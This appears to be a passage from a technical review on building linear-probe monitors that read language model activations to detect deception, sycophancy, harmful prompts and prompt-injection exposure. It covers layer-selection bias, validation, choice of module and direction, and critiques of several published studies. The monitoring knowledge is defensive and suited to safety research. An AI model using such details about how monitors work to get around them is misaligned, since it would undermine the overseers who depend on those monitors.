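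Picking the layer with the highest score favours layers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly what 250 unsafe and 250 harmless test prompts would give. If the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score about 0.83 on average, and the best of 36 about 0.84. Real errors are far from independent, because every layer is tested on the same prompts and neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vectors, so the bias is usually smaller.

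Acharya and colleagues measured this bias by fitting probes at 12 evenly spaced layers for eleven spelling tasks with 800 examples each. They split the data into three folds and tested on each in turn, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. The best layer on the test data scored 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the layer chosen this way, depending on the task. They note that the true bias could be slightly larger, because the accuracies used to choose a layer came from probes trained partly on the test fold.

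An optimism of 0.019 is about the size of layer 22's lead over the last layer in Qwen3-4B, although that lead was in macro-F1. A gap this small needs checking on a separate test set before anyone relies on it.

The bias can also be much larger. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied networks that process recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They define the selection penalty as

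$$\pi = \max_l M_l^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{l}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{l} = \arg\max_l M_l^{\text{val}}$$

where $M_l$ is the probe's score at layer $l$ on the test or validation data. The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of network and task, and reached 0.191 in one. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer when the test data chose the layer, and did worse than the output layer when the validation data chose it. These are not language models, and one of the three test sets had only 159 recordings from four people, so the noise was probably unusually large. Small test sets are common in safety work too, however. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has 54 examples.

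Di Cicco shows how to avoid the bias when data is limited. He randomly split 444 programming tasks into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this 50 times. Within each training set, he used five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and the penalty strength together. He then retrained the probe on the whole training set and scored it once on the test set. This procedure, called nested cross-validation, gave an average AUROC of 0.881.

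The choice of layer was unstable. Di Cicco compared only layers 29 to 36, and layer 30 was selected most often, but in just 16 of the 50 splits. Layer 29 was selected in 13 splits and layer 33 in 8. This instability didn't matter, because the average cross-validated AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across all eight layers. Layer 30's lead is therefore not meaningful, and when layers perform this similarly, the developer can choose among them for other reasons, such as cost.

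Recall at a 1% false positive rate matters most in deployment, but it is harder to use for choosing a layer. With 250 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring ones, so recall is very noisy. A developer with little data might do better to narrow the choice to a few layers using AUROC or cross-entropy loss, and use recall only for a final comparison on a large set of harmless traffic.

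### Testing on a different kind of data

A perfect score on held-out examples of the same kind is weak evidence of how well a probe will work in deployment. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on true statements that the model was partway through repeating. The system prompt described the model as either honest or deceptive. Three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out statements. The best probe scored 0.992 on another test in which the system prompt distinguished honest from deceptive cases. On role-play scenarios in which the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best score was 0.706.

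Like a probe, the choice of layer can overfit to the style of the training text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them on the same facts in other styles. The average performance gap between styles was 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook examples, and about 0.095 when it was chosen using all four styles. The probes were trained only on textbook language in both cases, so a few examples of the new styles were useful even when used only to choose the layer.

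*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) ranks layers in its sweep by the average AUROC of probes trained on one domain and tested on another. This suggests putting several kinds of text in the second part of a monitor's data, and keeping at least one other kind out of both training and selection for the final test. Otherwise, the final test only shows how well the monitor handles shifts the developer had already thought of.

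### What the model's output already reveals

A high score at a layer may also reflect information that a simpler monitor could read from the output. Thomas Carmichael tests for this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*.

Carmichael's target is how badly the model predicts each token of Wikipedia text. The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The model's confidence (the probability of its top choice) already predicts much of this loss. He therefore fits a regression that predicts the loss from the confidence and the length of the activation vector. Tokens with a higher loss than the regression predicts get the label 1, and the rest get 0. He then trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the residual stream.

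To score the probe, he ranks the tokens by probe score and by actual loss, removes whatever the ranks of confidence and vector length explain, and correlates what remains. This partial Spearman correlation is 0 if the probe adds nothing and 1 if the remaining ranks agree perfectly.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw signal on average, and between 43.8% and 75.8% in individual models. A sweep for this target would therefore have measured mostly confidence.

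For a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations and controlled for its predictions as well. This reduced the correlation at GPT-2's best layer, the eighth of twelve, to 0.140, about a quarter of the raw signal. The probe at that layer still captures something that this network failed to get from the final layer.

Roy and colleagues compared probes with the model's own confidence more directly, as ways to detect wrong trivia answers. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's average confidence in its answer beat the best probe. For Pythia-6.9B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.761 and the probe 0.660. The probe still has the advantage that it can run before the model has written anything.

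The right baseline depends on the target. Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicted whether the code would work, with an AUROC of 0.657. When he removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the activations, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explained little of its performance. Harmful prompts in a safety dataset may also be longer than harmless ones or contain different words. A sweep is easier to interpret if the developer plots the best such baseline next to the curve, because only performance above that baseline justifies reading activations.

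### Models with no good layer

Carmichael's main result concerns Pythia, a suite of eight language models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and similar training settings. He also included a version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text with duplicates removed. The table gives the best correlation he found in each model after controlling for confidence.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Best correlation |
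|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads stay near 0.10, while the others range from 0.21 to 0.38. In these weak models, the score is about 0.10 at every depth, so choosing a different layer doesn't help. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, raised the score on separate test data only from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged about zero, so a faint signal remains.

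Carmichael chose layers more carefully than most. He first swept the layers with one random seed to shortlist four or five per model, then used seven more probes with new seeds to choose between them. In the models where he reports the comparison, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015, far less than the gap between the two groups of Pythia models.

His experiments also show that probes trained with different seeds can agree closely and still be wrong if they all have too little data. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with 150 training tokens for each entry of the activation vector, the correlation was about 0.15 with little variation between seeds. With 600 tokens per entry, it was 0.215. A developer who finds no good layer should first try again with more examples.

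### A signal that came and went during training

The Pythia project saved copies of its models throughout training. Carmichael took two models whose activation vectors are the same size and ran his sweep on ten saved copies of each.

| Training step | 1B: correlation | 1B: best layer | 1.4B: correlation | 1.4B: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 12 | 0.297 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 12 | 0.314 | 18 |
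| 4,000 | 0.226 | 8 | 0.254 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 12 | 0.123 | 13 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 10 | 0.113 | 17 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 10 | 0.214 | 13 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 10 | 0.125 | 17 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 10 | 0.106 | 17 |

The 1.4B model had a strong signal early in training, so a design with 24 layers and 16 heads can evidently support one. Later training removed this signal, even as the model became better at predicting text. Its final perplexity was 18.4, compared with 20.6 for the 1B model.

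Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves the signal, but the results in the table look less consistent than that. The 1.4B model recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000, within the range of the healthy models, and lost the signal again by step 128,000. The 1B model fell to 0.134 and then recovered. With one training run per model, it's hard to know how much the last row depends on when training stopped. However, all three runs with this design ended within 0.006 of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if the final values depended mainly on the stopping point.

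A monitor that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. The best layer also moved in the 1.4B model, from 18 to 10 and then back up to 17. A developer should repeat the sweep for every new version, even if the architecture is the same and the benchmark scores are better.

Fine-tuning may change the layers less than a long stretch of pretraining does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base and chat models in the Llama and Qwen families and found that the best layer for detecting falsehoods was the same in both versions within each family. In Carmichael's experiments, instruction tuning raised the correlation from 0.215 to 0.312 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and changed it by less than 0.04 in the larger models. These results are a reason to expect that a layer chosen before fine-tuning will still work afterward, but a sweep takes so little compute that it is still worth checking.

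### What the Pythia result leaves open

Per-token loss is not a safety property. The paper mentions deception labels and refusals as possible targets for the same method but doesn't test them. It did find a clear limit in a related case, where Carmichael's probes performed near chance at detecting when a model was confidently stating a falsehood. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, their AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.568 for three chat models.

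The practical benefit was also small for the target he did study. When the GPT-2 probe and the confidence monitor could each flag 20% of tokens, the probe caught errors that confidence missed, and these made up 14.9% of all errors. A random monitor in place of the probe would have reached 13.0%, simply because it flags different tokens.

Depth and head count are completely confounded in the Pythia suite. No other model in it has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the experiment can't show whether depth, head count or their combination matters. Separating them would require training new models that differ in one respect at a time.

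The comparisons between model families are observational. Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.286, while Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had about 0.09. Mistral 7B reached 0.313, although it has the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size as Llama 3.1 8B, so these features can't be the whole explanation. The two models differ in training data and methods, but the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

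By Carmichael's measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has no good layer for monitoring per-token loss. In the chat version, however, Bajwa and Poesio's linear probe separated honest from deceptive system prompts perfectly at layer 12, and almost perfectly on a new set of scenarios. A model can evidently lack one readable signal and have another, so a flat curve for per-token loss is no reason to give up on monitoring the model for something else. A good curve for one target also doesn't guarantee a good curve for another.

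### How far the best layer moves

Published sweeps disagree widely about the best depth, even for similar targets.

| Target | Model | Best layer, as share of depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answer | GPT-2 Small | 9% | Roy and colleagues |
| Wrong trivia answer | Pythia-6.9B | 25% | Roy and colleagues |
| Wrong trivia answer | Pythia-1.4B | 47% | Roy and colleagues |
| Wrong trivia answer | GPT-2 XL | 59% | Roy and colleagues |
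| Wrong trivia answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | Roy and colleagues |
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* |
| Loss beyond confidence | Gemma 3 4B | 18% | Carmichael |
| Loss beyond confidence | Mistral 7B | 69% | Carmichael |

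The range from 9% to 85% in the trivia study probably overstates the real variation. Each model answered 500 questions, and GPT-2 Small got only about 66 of them right. With so few correct answers, the AUROC at any one layer has a sampling error of 0.03 to 0.04. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73 even at the best layer and token position, so the measured peak can easily fall at the wrong layer. Roy and colleagues also found a peak at 0% of depth for Pythia-410M, but they leave open whether it is real or comes from a fault in how they extracted the activations.

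Bajwa and Poesio's comparison is cleaner, since only the target and its data change. They attribute the order of the three targets to the targets' complexity. The deception probe has to detect one contrast in the system prompt, the sycophancy probe has to combine the reply with the truth of the user's claim, and the high-stakes probe has to account for a whole situation. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three targets, each with its own dataset and prompt format.

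The difference between the best layers also matters less than it appears to in the table. The deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the researchers picked layer 12 because it was the earliest with the top score. At least on this data, a single monitor at layer 20 could serve all three targets, since that layer is the best for high stakes, one layer from the best for sycophancy and nearly perfect for deception. But the deception scores are too close to perfect to show which layer is better, so the developer would need to compare the layers again on harder examples, such as the role-play scenarios.

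Differences between studies are even harder to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio's best layer for high stakes was at 63% of depth. An earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues used the same training data but chose layer 31 of 80, or 39%. The earlier study used a model with 70 billion parameters, a logistic regression probe and accuracy as its criterion, and any of these could explain the gap.

Two studies of attacks on language models differ on how to choose the layer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) detects malicious prompts by reading activations about two thirds of the way through three recent models, because the distinction is easiest to read linearly there. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes at every layer of eight models to detect whether an agent has encountered instructions planted by an attacker. The probes worked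 best at different depths in different models, and the paper recommends choosing the layer separately for each one. Some models had a wide range of good layers, while others had a narrow one. A fixed rule is fine for a model with a wide range, but a developer can't know whether their model has one without testing probes across its layers.

Reading between 50% and 70% of depth, for example, would include the peaks for sycophancy and high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. It would miss the deception peak, but the layers in this range up to about layer 20 are on the deception plateau. This range works less well for the trivia probes, although it's unclear how many of those peaks are real.

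### What a peak in the middle means

Many curves rise through the early layers, peak in the middle or later, and fall slightly at the end. Every layer contains the same information about the label, so the shape must come from how easily the probe can use that information.

A fairly convincing explanation for the rise is that attention takes several layers to bring the relevant words to the position that the probe reads, and the model needs more layers to combine them. Acharya and colleagues saw two stages of this when they asked models for a word's last letter and probed the final token of the question. Accuracy rose at around 10% of depth in models of every size, then rose again past the halfway point, much more in bigger models. They think the early rise may occur because the word's spelling carries over to the neighbouring token. The late rise depended mostly on the question asking for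 that specific letter.

A sweep that reports only the best layer would mix these two signals. Something similar could happen with harmful requests, where an early peak might come from alarming words and a later one from the meaning of the whole prompt. The two peaks would look alike on ordinary test data, but a test set of harmless prompts containing alarming words would distinguish them.

The fall near the end is less well understood. Di Cicco suggests that the last layers stop maintaining general features and turn to predicting the next token. This common view may well be right, but the fall in his own data is so small that it hardly needs explaining. The AUROC fell from 0.878 at layer 30 to 0.873 at layer 36, a drop smaller than the uncertainty in his overall result.

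Another possibility is that the information is still there in a form that a linear probe can't read. If so, a small neural network should do much better than a linear probe at the last layer. Jeon and colleagues tried such a probe on their brain-recording networks, and it raised the score by more than three points in at most one of 18 cases. They also replaced the average over positions with a learned weighting, which made the results slightly worse. With the data available, a modest probe could not undo the last layers' effect on the signal.

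Some middle peaks come from chance. If a 36-layer model had a flat curve with equal independent noise at each layer, the highest score would fall somewhere other than the first or last layer 94% of the time. A middle layer occasionally scoring higher than the last is therefore weak evidence that the target is more readable there. A hump that appears consistently across many splits is much stronger evidence.

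Some peaks in readability come from the network's design rather than from anything it learned. In one of Jeon and colleagues' networks, an early layer beat the output by 0.202 on recordings of people imagining movements, and the advantage remained when the layer was chosen properly. But a copy of the network with random weights had a similar curve across layers. An untrained copy is a useful control for language models too. If it peaks at the same layer as the trained model, the probe is probably detecting the words of the prompt, mixed by random weights, rather than a judgement computed by the model about them.

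A peak also doesn't show where the model uses the target. Bajwa and Poesio added each behaviour's direction to the activations and measured how much this changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the behaviour was present. For high stakes and sycophancy, the effect was strongest at layers 6 to 10, while the best layers for detection were 20 and 19 respectively. The two coincided only for deception. Therefore, any criterion based on how strongly a layer influences the output, including a Gramian built from derivatives, could put a monitor ten layers too early.

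### Searching for the best layer

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, propose to find the best layer without trying them all. They use Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial is expensive. It fits a smooth curve with error bars, called a Gaussian process, to the layers tried so far and uses it to decide which layer to try next. The choice maximises the expected improvement:

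$$\text{EI}(l) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; U(l) - U_{\text{best}}\big)\right]$$

Here $U(l)$ is the unknown value of layer $l$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value found so far. A layer has a high expected improvement if the curve predicts a high value there or if the error bars are wide.

The value of a layer combines two terms:

$$U(l) = w\,\tilde{A}(l) - (1-w)\,\tilde{L}(l)$$

$\tilde{A}$ is the probe's recall at a false positive rate of 10%, and $\tilde{L}$ is the harm the probe supposedly does to the model's ability to predict text. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, and $w$ sets their relative weight.

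The second term makes little sense for a monitor, because a probe that only reads activations doesn't change the model's predictions. Training the probe could harm predictions if it also changed the model. The paper mentions adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model, but it also describes the language model as frozen. The search algorithm computes the harm from a formula instead of measuring it, and in that formula the harm grows with the separation between true and hallucinated activations.

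The objective therefore penalises the layers where the two classes are easiest to tell apart. If $w$ is 0.5, a layer with both the best recall and the largest separation gets a value of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, the same as a layer that is worst on both. Setting $w$ to 1 avoids the problem and leaves recall as the only criterion, which is what an ordinary sweep would use.

The rescaling is also difficult in practice because it uses the highest and lowest values over the layers, which the developer doesn't know until they have tried every layer. A search could rescale by the layers tried so far, but the value of a layer would then change as the search went on.

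Liang and Wang support the method with a theorem about regret, the difference between the best layer's value and the value of the layer tried. After $T$ trials, the total regret satisfies

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U(l^*) - U(l_t)\big) \le C_1\sqrt{T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T} + C_2$$

where $l^*$ is the best layer, $\beta_T$ controls how much the search explores and $\gamma_T$ measures how much the trials can reveal about the curve. If the bound grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret goes to zero, so the search eventually tries layers as good as the best one.

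The theorem assumes that each trial picks the layer with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty, but the paper's algorithm uses expected improvement. The theorem also only describes what happens as the number of trials goes to infinity. This adds nothing for a model with 28 layers, where trying each layer once finds the best one exactly, apart from noise in the scores.

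The search tried three random layers and then made five further choices. It selected layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, but layer 29 would be the output of the last one if the numbering counts the embedding as layer 1. Liang and Wang don't compare either result with a full sweep, so we can't tell whether the search found the best layer. The paper's largest gains come from replacing linear probes with small neural networks rather than from the choice of layer.

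Eight trials instead of 28 would save 20 rounds of probe training. That hardly matters for linear probes on saved activations, since running the language model takes most of the compute, and one run produces the activations for every layer. The search also returns a single layer, while the sweep returns the whole curve and shows whether the best layer sits on a plateau or a narrow spike. A developer who believes the curve is smooth can still average neighbouring layers after a full sweep and get much of the benefit of the Gaussian process.

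Bayesian search would be more useful if each trial required fine-tuning the language model, or if there were too many candidates to list. Neither is true when the developer is choosing one layer from a few dozen. But the number of candidates grows quickly if the developer also considers attention outputs, MLP outputs and individual heads within each layer.

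## Choosing what to read inside a layer

A developer who reads activations outside the residual stream has to choose a module inside the layer and then a direction to read in that module. Either choice can matter as much as the choice of layer.

### The choice of module

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight sites in every layer of nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The sites were the rescaled inputs to attention and the MLP, the outputs of both modules, the residual stream after each module, and the MLP's neurons before and after the nonlinear function. At each site, they averaged the activations over the tokens of a text and trained a logistic regression probe on the average. The 24 tasks, none of them about safety, covered 31 languages and included sorting news by topic and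 recognising sentiment or sarcasm.

The study took more than 54,000 probes. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Rescaled MLP input, 60% depth | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
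| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The best site beat the last layer's residual stream by 2 to 4 percentage points. Moving the probe from the last layer to 60% of depth, still on the residual stream, gained only about 0.5 points on average. Switching to the rescaled MLP input at the same depth gained another 1.9. This input was the best site in eight of the nine models. Its best depth was always between 50% and 70%, with Qwen3 around 70% and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 near 50%.

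Odonnat and colleagues recommend reading the rescaled MLP input at 60% of depth, without any search. This rule captured 86% of the possible gain, though that figure is probably slightly optimistic because they chose the rule from the same test results. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the models, the rule gained 10.9 points on a Polish sentiment task and lost 2.7 on Korean sarcasm, and the effect on a safety target could fall anywhere in that range.

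### Why rescaling might help

The MLP's input is the residual stream after attention, with its length removed:

$$n_l = g \odot \frac{h_l + a_l}{\text{rms}(h_l + a_l)}$$

Here rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries, $g$ holds one learned weight per entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This step adds no information, so any advantage must come from making the information easier for the probe to use.

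One likely reason is that tokens with very long vectors dominate an average of the raw stream, whereas rescaling before averaging gives all tokens similar influence. The training method may matter too. Each probe had only 8 to 16 examples per label and a fixed penalty on its weights, which favoured entries with large values. In a parallel study of image models, Odonnat and colleagues standardised every entry before training, but they describe no such step for the language models. With standardised entries, the rescaled MLP input was the best site in only 9.3% of the image experiments, while the MLP neurons after the nonlinear function were best in 64.8%. This is only weak evidence, because image models differ from language models in other ways. But a developer who standardises the activations and has thousands of examples may see smaller gains than those in the table.

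The evidence on safety targets is more limited. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* found that attention and MLP activations beat the residual stream at detecting harmful chemistry requests, and that the residual stream was often the weakest of all the sites.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) notes that a probe on a module's output tests what that module has written to the residual stream. The output leaves out the variation that earlier layers added, which helps if this module computes the target. If an earlier layer computed the target, the module's output may not contain it at all. A developer therefore has to test the sites. With eight sites per layer, a 36-layer model has 288 candidates, which makes it even more important to choose among them using validation data.

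### A claimed sixfold improvement

David Cappelli of VecP Labs makes a much larger claim in a post on the forum LessWrong. By his measure, the MLP output at layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini separates harmful from harmless prompts 6.2 times better than the residual stream after the layer. He reports gains of 2.0 to 3.9 times in five other models. LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on AI, but his measure of separation is a more serious problem.

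Cappelli averages the activations for each class and computes

$$s = 1 - \cos(\mu_1, \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the harmful mean and $\mu_0$ the harmless mean. The result was 0.3924 for the MLP output and 0.0632 for the residual stream. He blames noise in the stream for the drop. However, the cosine compares only the two means, so it hardly registers how much prompts vary within a class.

A shared offset alone can produce the same drop. Suppose the harmful mean is $(2, 1)$ and the harmless mean is $(2, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.6, so $s = 0.4$. Adding $(3.3, 1)$ to every activation moves the means to $(5.3, 2)$ and $(5.3, 0)$ and reduces $s$ to 0.064, which is 6.2 times smaller. The distance between the means is still 2, and the spread within each class hasn't changed.

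A linear probe isn't affected. Before the shift, weights $w = (0, 1)$ and constant $b = 0$ give the two means scores of 1 and −1, before the squeeze into a probability. After the shift, the same weights with $b = -1$ give 1 and −1 again. For any offset $c$, replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot c$ restores every score:

$$w \cdot (h + c) + (b - w \cdot c) = w \cdot h + b$$

Centring the data doesn't fix the measure, because once the overall average is subtracted, the two class means always point in exactly opposite directions and $s$ is 2 at every site. All the differences Cappelli found between sites therefore depend on the size of the shared offset relative to the gap between the classes, and the offset doesn't affect the probe.

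His recommendation to read the MLP output could still be right, because the real residual stream carries extra variation that can hurt a probe. But his numbers don't show it. The default test has eight prompts per class, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I bake a cake?", which differ in wording as well as intent. The published script also reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the MLP figures. Training the same probe at both sites and comparing the two on new prompts would show which site works better for a given model.

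### Finding the direction

There are several ways to find the direction that a linear probe reads, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose each activation has two entries and there are four prompts:

| Prompt | Activation | First entry plus second | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (11, 9) | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless, chemistry | (9, 11) | 20 | −2 |
| Harmful, finance | (−9, −11) | −20 | 2 |
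| Harmless, finance | (−11, −9) | −20 | −2 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, without using the labels. The covariance matrix of these four activations is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 101 & 99 \\ 99 & 101 \end{bmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvectors $(1, 1)$, with a variance of 200, and $(1, -1)$, with a variance of 2. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance and indicates which topic a prompt is about. Harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic get the same value on this component, and its AUROC for detecting harm is 0.5. The second component accounts for 1% of the variance but separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

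The difference of means does use the labels. Its direction is $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, which here is $(2, -2)$, the correct direction. It works because each class has the same mix of topics. If three quarters of the harmful examples were about chemistry and three quarters of the harmless ones about finance, the means would be $(6, 4)$ and $(-6, -4)$, and $\Delta$ would be $(12, 8)$. The probe would then mostly detect chemistry, scoring a harmless chemistry prompt 196 and a harmful finance prompt −196.

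Something similar happens in large models. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a difference of means for each of six properties, using pairs of prompts in which one prompt was modified. In Qwen3-235B, one component held 96.1% of the variation among the six differences, apparently because they all reflected the presence of a modification. Trained probes for the same properties had nearly perpendicular directions, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05. A developer who monitors several properties may therefore need a direction for each, and together these directions form a small subspace.

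The whitened direction corrects for variation that has nothing to do with the target. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within the classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction with the largest gap between the means relative to the spread within each class:

$$\max_w \frac{(w^\top \Delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad \text{solved by } w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the weight on directions that vary a lot within a class. In the example with unequal topics, all the variation within a class is along $(1, 1)$, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse because the variance along $(1, -1)$ is zero. The usual remedy is to add a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which gives

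$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta = \frac{10}{150 + \lambda}(1, 1) + \frac{2}{\lambda}(1, -1)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are about $(2.07, -1.93)$, and this direction separates all four prompts into harmful and harmless. With $\lambda = 10$, a harmless chemistry prompt again scores higher than a harmful finance prompt. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

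A heavy weight penalty in logistic regression similarly favours directions with high variance, which can make a probe miss a faint signal. Standardising the entries only partly helps, because the useful direction can be a combination of entries that already have the same variance, as in the balanced example.

Too little penalty can make a probe rely on chance correlations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses ordinary regression probes one principal component at a time. Without a penalty, the weight on each component is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a chance correlation can give a large weight to a direction with almost no variance. The paper argues that such probes favour directions along which editing the activations doesn't have the expected effect. A monitor doesn't edit activations, but a weight that came from chance will also fail on new prompts, so the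 penalty needs tuning on validation data at every site.

### A procedure for one layer and one direction

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, use LDA to choose the layer. For each kind of risk, their procedure has four steps:

1. Take 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and save the activations from every layer.
2. Compute the LDA direction at each layer.
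3. Project 50 safe and 50 unsafe validation prompts onto each direction and choose the layer with the highest AUROC.
4. Train a new linear probe, either logistic regression or a support vector machine, on the full activations at that layer.

The tests covered eight small models, four of which generate text. Logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B reached F1 scores of 0.990 for finance, 0.878 for attempts to override a model's instructions, and 0.749 for implicit hate speech.

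The chosen layer was within 0.015 AUROC of the best layer for all eight models on the five datasets checked. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.04, so a procedure this noisy would often miss a narrow peak. Many layers were probably nearly as good as each other, which makes the result weak evidence that LDA selects layers well. Activations in Llama-3.2-3B also have 3,072 entries, so 500 examples can't give an invertible $\Sigma$, and any implementation of LDA needs a workaround such as a small $\lambda$.

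The single direction in the title is a weaker finding than it sounds, because every two-class linear probe reads one direction. A good score shows that this direction is enough, but others might work just as well. Ermellino and colleagues also present a causal test, in which they subtract a multiple of the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts and feed the result back into the same probe. The probe then classifies almost all of them as safe, which has to happen because subtracting $\alpha$ times the unit vector along $w$ lowers the probe's score by $\alpha\|w\|$, whatever the language model does with the direction. The test would need to run the remaining layers on the edited activations to show that the model uses it.

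This doesn't matter for a monitor, which only has to detect the unsafe prompts. The procedure finds a usable layer with 600 labelled examples.

### When the signal has low variance

Classical sensor placement often starts by compressing the data to its leading principal components. Methods such as QR pivoting then choose the sensors that best reconstruct those components. If the target lies outside them, the compression discards it before the sensors are chosen.

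This is a risk in transformers because a few directions can dominate the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first principal component in Pythia-160M accounted for 5% of the variance at the embeddings and about 93% at layers 3 to 5. In copies with random weights, it never accounted for much more than 5%, so the dominant direction comes from training. In the trained model, the final normalisation step reduced the component's share from 64% to 6%. The rescaling before each MLP may have a similar effect, which would be another reason probes do well there.

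*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. A common rule for compressing data is to keep 90% of the variance, which here would discard the other 766 dimensions. The study also found that in Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance at block 15 overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the output of block 31.

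Several targets seem to lie in directions with much less variance. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael's probe for per-token loss in the smallest GPT-2 had a cosine of 0.002 with the first principal component, and the first ten components accounted for 3.7% of the probe's direction. Carmichael concludes that standard dimensionality reduction would miss the signal.

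These two numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction would have 1.3% in common with the first ten components on average, so 3.7% is above chance. A small weight also doesn't prove that a component contributes little to the score, because the component's values may be huge. A cleaner test would be to train one probe on the first ten components and another on the rest.

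*Fresh in memory* (2025) provides more direct evidence. A linear probe could identify which of two datasets a model had been fine-tuned on more recently, but the two groups overlapped completely when plotted on the first two components. In that case, the dominant directions evidently contained almost no information about the target.

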